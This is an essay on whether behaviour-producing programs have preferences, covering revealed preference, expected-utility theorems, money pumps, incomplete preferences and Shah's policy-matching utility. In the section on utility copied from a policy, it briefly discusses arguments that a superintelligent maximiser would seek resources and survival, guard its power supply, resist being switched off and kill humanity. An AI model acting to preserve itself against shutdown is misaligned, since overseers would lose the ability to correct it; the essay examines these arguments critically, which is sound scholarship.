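# Whether a Program That Produces Behavior Can Be Said to Have Preferences

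## The question and the terms it needs

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher from one's own point of view, and we attribute preferences to many things besides people. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so someone might say that it wants the room at 20 degrees. A chess program leaves a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook a few moves later, and its opponent says that it doesn't want to lose the rook. A man walks from his office to a café because he wants a cappuccino. The grammar is the same in each case. What would make such a sentence true of the man but false of the thermostat, and would it be true of the chess program?

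In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. McCarthy granted that nobody needs these to understand a thermostat, and the example was partly a provocation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence gives a contrasting example in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*. One could describe a pocket calculator as choosing to display "4" when somebody types in 2 + 2, but the description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. So we can sometimes describe a machine as choosing even when the description isn't useful. It is less clear whether such a description can still be true.

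### Histories, policies and programs

A simple example from the same chapter is enough to define the main terms. A robot vacuum cleaner works in an apartment of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. Its sensors register which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, or suck up dirt.

A **history** is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment, such as "A dirty, suck, A clean, move right, B dirty."

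A **policy** is an input-output rule that specifies what a system would do, or with what probability, after every possible history. One policy for the cleaner is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

A **program** is the internal procedure that produces the behavior, whether or not it is software. In an old thermostat, it is a strip of metal that bends as it warms and opens a switch. A brain also runs a program in this sense.

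A policy is complete in the sense that it covers every history the cleaner could go through, although only one will happen. With four possible observations and three actions, each step can go twelve ways, which makes about 62 billion histories of ten steps. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy in this general way, as a function from a history and a new observation to a probability for each action. The policy and the surroundings together determine how likely any history is, which is the product of the probabilities of the observation and the action at each step.

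Different programs can have the same policy. Suppose one cleaner uses a table with four lines and takes the action listed for its current observation. Another chooses its actions by search, using a small model of the apartment instead of a table. In this model, sucking cleans the current square, clean squares stay clean, and the square out of sight counts as dirty at the start of every plan. At each step, the program goes through all nine two-move plans, adds the number of clean squares after the first move to the number after the second, and makes the first move of the plan with the highest total.

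| Observation | Line in the lookup table | Best plan in the search | Total for that plan | Best total with any other first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dirty | suck | suck, then anything | 2 | 1 |
| A, clean | right | right, then suck | 3 | 2 |
| B, dirty | suck | suck, then anything | 2 | 1 |
| B, clean | left | left, then suck | 3 | 2 |

The two cleaners make the same move on every observation, and neither program takes account of anything earlier, so they behave identically over any possible history. Nobody could tell them apart without timing them or opening the case. Internally, they have little in common. Only the search procedure contains something that counts clean squares, and philosophers disagree about whether that bears on which cleaner, if either, wants a clean floor.

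### Utility and reward

A **utility function** assigns numbers to outcomes or histories, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the function could assign the three drinks 3, 2 and 1, or equally 900, 2 and −5. A function like this is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters.

A *cardinal* utility function also records how large the gaps between options are. The usual way to measure these gaps is with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces this approach to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. For example, the coffee drinker might find getting tea for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of coffee and a 40 percent chance of water. If coffee is set at 10 and water at 0, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 ×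 0 = 6 on average, so tea gets 6.

Doubling every number and adding 5 gives coffee 25, tea 17 and water 5. The gamble is then worth 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17, still equal to tea. Squaring the original numbers would keep their order but put the gamble at 60 and tea at 36, wrongly implying that the drinker prefers the gamble. In general, adding any constant to a cardinal utility function, or multiplying it by any positive number, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since converting between them takes only a positive multiplier and a constant, and both describe the same temperatures.

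A single utility number therefore means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the numbers to the wording of a sentence. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event in different forms, and two utility functions can likewise differ in every value yet express the same preference. Nobody can compare two agents by their utilities either, so a coffee drinker who assigns coffee a utility of 1,000 doesn't necessarily want it more than one who assigns it 10.

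A **reward function** is a utility function given step by step, as a number for each state and action. The cleaner's reward function could give one point per clean square at each step. The value of a history is then the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. This is convenient for computation, but it limits what the numbers can express. Someone with two free afternoons might prefer visiting each of two parks once to visiting either one twice. The value of the second visit then depends on which park they visited first, and a reward that depends only on the present visit cannot reflect that. Abel and Ho recount a general theorem that in any finite environment where the next state depends only on the present state and action, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward function can reproduce.

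In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems on reward, a person usually writes the reward function to encourage some behavior, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The function can end up rewarding behavior the designer didn't want. Russell and Norvig imagine a designer who scores a vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in a shift. The machine would score best by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor, and cleaning it up again. Bowling and colleagues separate an agent's own goals from the goals a designer has for it. A reward function written by a designer is at most evidence of what the designer wanted, and it doesn't establish what the trained machine prefers or whether it prefers anything.

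### Three answers to what a preference is

If a utility function describes a system's behavior well, the fact it describes could be a pattern in the system's choices, something a good interpreter would say about the system, or a state inside the system that causes the choices.

Economists have moved between these answers. For most of the nineteenth century they took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and held that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Irving Fisher attacked this idea in 1892, as did Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that since nobody could measure such a quantity, social scientists should keep to the order of people's preferences. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen proposed dropping the quantities altogether, though they still considered a preference a mental evaluation. In 1938 Paul Samuelson dropped the mental part as well and suggested defining preference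 by choice. How many economists accepted this view is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely did not, while Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find it still influential and even dominant in some subfields.

Under Samuelson's definition, a preference is a pattern in choices. In the simplest version, an agent ranks X at least as high as Y if it picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of this view in 2008, under which two economic theories with the same implications for choice count as the same theory. The two vacuum cleaners would then have the same preferences, since they would choose alike in every situation. A preference also couldn't cause choices, because it would only summarize them, as a runner's average speed summarizes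 a run.

The interpreter's answer adds beliefs and a standard of rationality. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of its behavior. The philosopher of economics Don Ross similarly counts preferences as real when they help explain and predict behavior in a way that no other description does. On such a view, the calculator has no preferences worth mentioning and a good chess program may well have some, regardless of what happens inside either.

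Mentalists hold that preferences are inside the agent. Dietrich and List, who are mentalists, compare preferences to electrons, which nobody observes directly but physicists take to exist. In their view, psychology describes the agent at a higher level than neuroscience does, so they don't equate a preference with a particular event in the brain. In their example, a man goes out for a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. If he believed the reverse, the same want would keep him at his desk.

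Mentalists also point to preferences that no choice could express, such as which prize a ticket holder hopes to win in a lottery. Someone who defines preference by choice has to treat the ticket holder's statement of that hope as one more piece of behavior. Some mentalists attribute mental states to humans and perhaps the higher animals, but not to machines, plants or institutions, even when their behavior looks like choice. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, don't need that restriction. On their view, a machine could have a preference if one of its states played the right role.

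### What depends on the answer

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest turns down the last apple in the basket and has no dessert, though she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her preferences look inconsistent if preferences are patterns in choices among the foods. On the mentalist account, which treats preferences as states that cause choices, she may well want the apple both times and also want not to take the last piece of fruit. Somebody trying to serve her well needs to know which account to use. The choice also affects what counts as evidence, because on the mentalist account her own explanation, and perhaps even measurements of her brain, can bear on what she wants. Software faces the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where it infers a reward function from a person's behavior. *Utility Theory for Sequential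 Decision Making* (2022) warns that the inferred function may not be adequate unless the person's preferences meet conditions stricter than ordinary consistency.

Prediction raises a different problem, because an observer sees a few histories and never the whole policy. Psychologists move the water in a rat's maze to test whether the rat runs from habit or toward a goal. If it keeps running to the old place, they attribute the earlier runs to habit, and if it stops, they take that as evidence of a goal. Before the move, the two kinds of rat behave alike. An AI system in a situation its testers never tried poses the same problem, and having its code may not solve it. McCarthy noted that even with a program's complete listing, simulating the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, while a forecast from its ascribed beliefs and goals might need no computer. Dennett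 (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already made the point about chess programs, which by then were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. A human opponent did best to ask what move would be most rational, given the aims of chess. At that stage Dennett claimed only that the method worked and did not address whether the programs really had desires.

A further question is whether a system has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. On one theory of welfare, which philosophers developed for human beings, a person is better off the more of their wishes come true. Anyone who extends this theory to machines has to decide what counts as a wish. If a pattern in choices is enough, then a thermostat wired to a broken furnace has an unfulfilled wish, which few would accept. On a rival theory, welfare is a mental state such as happiness, and a machine could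 have preferences without having welfare.

Even people sometimes choose what is worse for themselves, out of concern for others, a sense of justice or loyalty to a tradition. The economist Amartya Sen made this argument in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from it that no single notion of preference can be closely tied both to what people choose and to what is good for them.

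## From consistent choices to a utility function: what the theorems prove

If a preference is a pattern in choices, as Samuelson proposed, we need to know which patterns fit a utility function. Economists and mathematicians have settled this for shopping at known prices and for choosing between gambles. Their theorems are correct, but they do not prove that any competent agent must act as if it had a utility function, though writers on AI often cite them as proof of this.

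### Choices from a budget

Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 5 loaves and no apples. A week later apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the same shopper spends $10 on 5 apples and no loaves. Each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for only $5.

No utility function fits both purchases if more food is always better. In the first week the shopper could have bought 10 apples for the same $10, so 5 loaves must be at least as good as 10 apples, and so better than 5 apples. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that 5 apples are better than 5 loaves.

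The **Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference** (GARP) excludes this kind of conflict. A shopper reveals a preference for basket X over basket Y by buying X when Y costs the same or less. A shopper who reveals a preference for X over Y and for Y over Z also reveals a preference for X over Z. GARP holds if a shopper who has revealed a preference for X over Y never buys Y when X would have cost less.

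In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits it. A function fits if it rises whenever the shopper gets more of every good and ranks each purchase at least as high as every basket that cost the same or less at the time.

The proof includes a method for building such a function. Suppose the shopper had instead bought 8 apples and 1 loaf in the first week, and 1 apple and 8 loaves in the second. Each basket cost $10 when the shopper bought it and would have cost $17 in the other week, so the purchases don't conflict. One function that fits sets a basket's utility to the smaller of its cost at the first week's prices and its cost at the second week's prices. Both purchases then have a utility of 10, and no basket the shopper could have afforded in either week has a higher one. This function is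 built entirely from prices, and many others would fit the same two purchases.

Purchases can fail GARP only because the economist makes two assumptions beforehand. The first is about which goods count as the same. If apples in the first week and apples in the second counted as different goods, the shopper would never have faced the same options twice, and no purchases could conflict. The second is that more is better. Without it, a function that gives every basket a utility of 5 would fit any record, since every purchase would be as good as every alternative. With both assumptions, experimenters can score people by how badly they fail the test.

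### Choices between gambles

Afriat's theorem gives an order of baskets but no meaningful gaps between them. The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s supplies the gaps. It deals with preferences over *lotteries*, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X. If both are true, the agent is indifferent.
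- **Transitivity:** an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and any third lottery Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for sure, and some other gamble between them is worse.

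An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof works much like the measurement of the coffee drinker's tastes. Coffee, the best outcome, has a utility of 1, water, the worst, has 0, and tea has 0.6. If a lottery offers equal chances of tea and water, independence allows the drinker to replace the tea with the equivalent gamble, a 60 percent chance of coffee. The lottery then gives a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent chance of coffee. Every lottery over the three drinks can be reduced to a single chance of coffee in this way. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the drinker prefers the lottery where it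 is higher.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reverses the nineteenth-century order of explanation. The preferences come first, and the theorist constructs a utility function to match them. Later theorems have the same form. Leonard Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Richard Jeffrey's assigns utility to events and doesn't require complete descriptions of the world, as Abram Demski explains in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020).

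The theorems give no reason to expect that an agent will satisfy the axioms. People use a different kind of argument to support that expectation.

### Money pumps

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than itself. Starting with an apple, this person pays a dealer one cent to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. They now have an apple again and three cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

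The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two assumptions about money that the argument needs: the person can combine fruit with money into packages that they also rank, and each swap is always worth some further amount to them, whatever they have already paid. It also describes how sensible people can break transitivity. Its example is a series of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between every such pair yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

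The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity differently in 1976. If "longer than" weren't transitive, we wouldn't know what it meant to measure length with a number, and Davidson thought the same of "preferred to." On this view, an agent's attitudes count as preferences only if we interpret them as transitive. If a machine kept trading in circles, the right conclusion might be that we had misread its preferences, or that it had none about fruit.

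Getting rid of cycles does very little to determine what an agent wants. An agent could rank three pizza toppings from best to worst in any of six ways and be safe from this money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an influential defense of arguments from self-defeating choices, when he says the argument imposes consistency on "whatever preferences are there."

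The possibility of a loss also doesn't guarantee that an agent will change its preferences. AI Impacts lists further conditions: the agent can detect the inconsistency, the losses are likely enough to matter to it, it cares about them, and it is able to alter its own preferences. Consistency can also require too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) cites a result by Modibo Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute in a reasonable time choices that obey the axioms, so an agent with such a utility function has to settle for approximations.

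### Gaps in preferences

Some writers on AI have developed the money pump into a more ambitious argument. They claim that *coherence theorems* show that any agent that doesn't act as if maximizing expected utility is liable to make *dominated* choices. A choice is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. They also claim that advanced AI systems won't make such choices, and conclude that these systems will act as if maximizing expected utility.

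In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for the first premise and found that none of them establishes it. Dominated choices don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, or Jeffrey. *Dutch book* arguments do show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but these arguments constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does link undominated policies to expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

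Completeness is the crucial assumption. An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it will end up with one of two things when it has to choose between them. In Thornley's example, you choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. You might be indifferent, as you would be between two pots of ten one-dollar bills each. You can test this by adding a dollar to one side. An extra dollar in either pot would make you prefer that pot, but an extra dollar with the egg might not make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have a *preferential gap*. You may still pick one, but that doesn't show that you rank the two equally.

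We can label the egg with a dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. You prefer A+ to A, so A+ must have a higher utility than A. To reflect your lack of preference between B and either of the other options, B would need the same utility as both A+ and A, which is impossible because their utilities differ.

Anyone with such a gap seems vulnerable to a money pump. You start with A+, and you know that a dealer will offer you B for it and then A for B. You have no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, so you might accept both trades. You would then have the egg but not the dollar, when you could have kept both.

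But unlike the person trading fruit, you can refuse without giving up anything you prefer, since you never preferred A to the album. Thornley proposes a rule: never choose an option that you rank below one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once you have traded A+ for the album, you keep the album rather than take A, because you prefer A+ to A. Thornley shows that agents can always follow the rule without going against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices.

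Under this rule, whether you swap the album for the egg can depend on what you gave up to get the album. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars can reproduce that dependence, and a function over whole histories can do so only because such functions can fit any behavior.

Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, rejects the rule. Gustafsson holds that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. By the time the dealer offers you the egg for the album, A+ is gone, and having once had it is no reason to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead take the success of Thornley's rule as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle. An agent can avoid this loss either by following the rule or by having complete preferences, so the need to avoid losses can't settle the disagreement, and the principle needs some other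 support. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences.

Thornley also has a narrower aim than Gustafsson, who asks what rationality requires. Thornley is making a prediction about machines, so it is enough that a capable machine could follow the rule. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is also interested in prediction, but suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose. Bales thinks the weak point is continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some bad outcome, and would still pay a whole penny if the risk were one in a billion or smaller. This violates continuity and looks odd, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything, because its penny buys a little safety. According to Bales, nobody has produced a money pump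 for continuity.

Some critics objected mainly to Thornley's title. They use "coherence theorem" for any result that connects avoiding some kind of self-defeating choice with some kind of consistency, and many such results exist. Accepting their use of the term doesn't answer Thornley's objection to the premise.

Incomplete preferences are also a realistic possibility. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Robert Aumann, who helped develop the theory of choice under uncertainty, as calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. They also give the example of a hard choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

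### A committee that must agree

Without completeness, an agent's preferences can still be described with numbers, but this takes a set of utility functions instead of one. Nau (2006) showed this in *The shape of incomplete preferences* by dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms. The agent prefers one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under every function in the set.

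John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a similar account. It describes an agent that likes any topping better than plain pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best of all, but never trades one topping for the other. Wentworth treats this agent as a committee of two, in which one member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. Plain pizza gives the members utilities of 0 and 0, pepperoni 1 and 0, mushroom 0 and 1, and both toppings 1 and 1. The committee accepts a trade of plain for pepperoni because the first member gains and the second loses nothing. It rejects a trade of pepperoni for mushroom because the first member's utility would fall, and it rejects the reverse trade because the second member's would.

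Wentworth claimed that a committee like this can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. Some preferences need more members than others, and mathematicians call the smallest number that works the *order dimension*. Wentworth's main real-life example was a financial market. Traders make a deal only if each expects to be no worse off, and which deals the market will accept depends on how earlier deals have distributed the wealth. Wentworth argued that nobody can pump money out of such a market, although it has no utility function of its own. Wentworth also guessed that human behavior is closer to a committee's than to a single maximizer's.

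But suppose the committee holds the egg, A, and the dealer will swap it for the album and then swap the album for A+. If the committee vetoes the first trade, it never gets the extra dollar. Nate Soares raised this objection in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, arguing that an agent whose preferences depend on its path can pass up free gains. Wentworth came to agree, and he and David Lorell withdrew the earlier claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

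Their argument uses two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change. These are the utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Suppose they used to end up with mushroom 40 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 30 percent, and the contract changes this to 30, 30 and 40. John's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with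 such gaps has an incentive to fill them, and that once it has, it will act like a single utility maximizer.

Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as a sketch and list its weak points. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and to plan ahead when they sign the contract but look no further than the next pizza when they trade. Thornley's reply focuses on this last condition. If John and David can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can make both trades without filling any gap. If they can't see it, they won't notice what they are missing and have no reason to change. That leaves cases where something else shapes a short-sighted agent in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution, and the training process of an AI system.

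In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) considers an agent that plans ahead. The agent compares whole plans, discards those that are worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest, without returning to anything it discarded earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen. The result covers both the trade down from A+ to A and the missed trade up from A to A+.

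Such an agent might still fill its gaps gradually, as each choice commits it to one side. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its walk doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off for the water. Petersen proves that for agents that can't foresee what options they will face, some gaps remain however many choices they make. A commenter in the discussion of *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* replied that the agent has merely done all its gap-filling at the start, when it picked a plan. The difference is hard to detect from a single walk, and shows up only if someone can run the same mule many times from the same starting point.

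Wentworth's construction left out gambles, which complicate matters further. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one of two closed boxes and the album in the other, and somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now gives you the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should prefer it, although you have no preference between the contents of the two boxes however the coin landed, which suggests that you needn't prefer either. A committee whose members each maximize expected utility would also prefer the left box, because every member does better on average with the extra dollar. So an agent can have a gap between two outcomes and still have a clear preference between gambles over them.

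### What "represented as" means

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, the theorem guarantees that it chooses as an expected utility maximizer would. Bales distinguishes two readings of this. The agent might contain a utility function and probabilities and use them to calculate what to do, or it might only act as if it did. The theorems support only the second, weaker reading. Any theorem about choice assigns the two vacuum cleaners the same utility functions, although only one of them adds up utilities.

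The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that even if an agent meets every axiom, its degrees of belief needn't be the probabilities used to represent its choices. He replaces each probability with a score equal to nine times the probability plus one, so certainty gets 10 and impossibility gets 1. A 60 percent chance gets 6.4 and a 40 percent chance gets 4.6. These add up to 11 rather than 10, so the scores break the laws of probability. But if the agent subtracts 1 from each score before multiplying it by a utility, it makes the same choices as it would using the probabilities. We therefore can't tell from its behavior which numbers are its real degrees of belief.

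The same trick works on utilities. The coffee drinker's original scale gave coffee 10, tea 6 and water 0. We can instead assign coffee 1,024, tea 64 and water 1, and value a gamble by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The gamble with a 60 percent chance of coffee then comes to 1,024^0.6 × 1^0.4 = 64, the same as tea, and every other choice also stays the same. But the step from water to tea, which was larger than the step from tea to coffee on the old scale, is far smaller on the new one. The drinker's choices therefore fix the sizes of these steps only once we assume that the drinker values a gamble by averaging its utilities, weighted by probability.

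Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg went further in 2011, arguing that representation theorems can't establish what an agent's utilities and degrees of belief are or justify the rule of maximizing expected utility. This is no problem for someone who takes preferences to be patterns in choice, since they can treat expected utility as the most convenient notation. But a mentalist, who takes a preference to be a state that causes choices, needs evidence that the theorems don't provide. Similarly, even if Wentworth's committee of two would make the same trades as some agent, that doesn't show that the agent has two parts.

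Each of these theorems takes as given either an agent's preferences or a record of choices that someone has already sorted into options. A traffic light cycles from green to yellow to red all day, using a little electricity at each change. If we counted those changes as choices, the light would look just like the person who kept paying to trade fruit. But nobody thinks that someone is exploiting the light, because nobody thinks it prefers yellow to green or wants to save electricity. AI Impacts notes that these arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

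Even when a machine seems to choose, someone has to specify its options. When both squares are clean, the robot vacuum cleaner goes right from square A and left from square B. If its options are "left" and "right," it reverses its preference at every step, but if they are "stay on this square" and "check the other one," it is perfectly consistent. The theorems apply once someone has picked a description of the options, but they provide no way to choose one.

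## Why any behavior fits some utility function

An observer who is free to choose how to describe a system's options can make any behavior look consistent by counting two options as different whenever anything before them was different. A simple recipe then produces a utility function that fits the behavior.

### A utility function copied from the policy

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this recipe in a much-discussed argument of 2018. Take any policy that specifies one definite action after every history. For each history h and action a, let

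U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The **policy-matching utility** U assigns 1 to whatever action the system's policy picks at each step, and never assigns more than 1 to any action, so the system maximizes U. For an ordinary vacuum cleaner, U assigns 1 to sucking when the square is dirty. For a faulty cleaner that drives into the wall whenever it sees dirt, U assigns 1 to driving into the wall.

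Shah's main example is a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator, so it just twitches. Suppose for now that the numbers come from a fixed list, which determines every twitch in advance. The policy-matching utility then gives 1 to each twitch the list produces. This doesn't mean that the robot is trying to twitch as much as possible. A capable machine with that aim might guard its power supply or stop people from switching it off, but this robot does nothing like that.

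The recipe needs modifying if a run can end early. Suppose a machine's policy is to switch itself off at once. A policy covers every history, so it also specifies what the machine would do if it were still running at the second step. Suppose it would then wait one step and switch itself off.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's own | switch off: 1 | none | none | 1 | 1 |
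| Wait first, then conform | wait: 0 | wait: 1 | switch off: 1 | 2 | 0 |

Waiting first deviates from the machine's policy once but leaves time to conform twice, so it scores higher than the policy that U was supposed to favor. Giving no reward after the first deviation fixes this. The simple version works if runs never end, as Shah had assumed. Subtracting 1 for each deviation and giving no reward for conforming would also work, because the machine would always score 0 and no policy could score higher.

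The person who paid to trade fruit in a circle can be called rational in the same way, since they may value the whole history, including its three trades. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the everyday example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, ending up in the same place with less money. The traveler wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come back, so the airline hasn't exploited them.

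Shah was attacking an argument about AI, which he set out in the discussion of *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The argument starts from the claim that a superintelligent agent will act as if maximizing expected utility, and concludes that the agent will pursue whatever helps with almost any goal, such as resources and its own survival, and will kill us all. But we can also model the twitching robot as maximizing expected utility, even though it doesn't pursue anything.

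The construction refutes any inference from "some utility function over histories fits this system's policy" to "this system has goals" or "this system is dangerous." The premise is true of every system with a definite policy, so we can't use it to tell which of them have goals. The construction doesn't affect the theorems or show that any particular machine lacks goals. Shah accepts that the argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but denies that intelligence and rationality alone establish that an agent cares about anything. A superintelligent expert system, for instance, might answer questions extremely well without caring what happened next.

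The policy-matching utility is also useless for prediction. After watching a machine for ten steps, an observer can write such a function for every policy that agrees with those steps, and together these functions allow any eleventh action. The observer would already have to know the machine's policy to pick the right function.

The policy-matching reward is also no use to a designer, because writing one for good behavior would require already knowing the right action in every situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes learning reward functions from interaction with users, partly because users understand the task only implicitly.

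### Random behavior

Now suppose the robot's numbers really are random, and at each step it twitches left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The policy no longer determines a single action at each step.

Suppose a robot twitches left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If we assign a utility of 0.7 to a left twitch and 0.3 to a right twitch, the robot averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per step. A robot that always twitched left would average 0.7, so the random robot doesn't maximize this function. If we instead assign a utility of 1 to a twitch in either direction, the random robot does maximize the function, but so does every other robot that twitches at every step, whatever its odds of twitching left or right.

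A utility function over histories can make a random policy one of the best, but never the only best. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so some deterministic policy always does at least as well. We could instead give the top score only to a robot that randomizes with exactly 70–30 odds, but we would then be scoring the odds themselves, which is no longer expected utility over histories.

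### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

A system's behavior depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, so an observer who may attribute any beliefs to it has even more freedom in explaining it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat this mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, where they imagine a theorist who knows a system's entire policy and asks which goals and beliefs would make that policy optimal.

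The theorist attributes to the system an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. This environment represents the world as the system "believes" it to be, and it need not resemble the real one. At each step it also produces a signal that is either success or nothing. The system can't see this signal, but its supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to achieve that goal in that environment.

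Every system has at least one permissible attribution. As a last resort, the theorist can say that the system believes success is impossible whatever it does. By that belief, its own policy is as good as any other.

That attribution fits everything, so we might ask for one that fits only the system in question. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an attribution exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. As noted above, a mixture can't beat the best policy in it, so no attribution fits a random policy alone.

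The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), constructs a test in its proof for deterministic policies. Sensor readings arrive at random, and each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as all earlier actions have matched the policy. After a mismatch, success is impossible. A system that always follows the policy has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of going n steps without success, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

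The vacuum cleaner, with its four possible observations, shows why any other policy does worse. Suppose a second cleaner behaves identically except that it moves right instead of sucking if its first reading is "A, dirty." The system and the environment act at the same moment in this framework, so the second cleaner makes its wrong move one step after the reading. The chance of that reading is 1/4, the chance that no success came with it is 1/4, and the chance that none comes during the wrong move is 1/4. The second cleaner therefore fails with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, while the original never fails.

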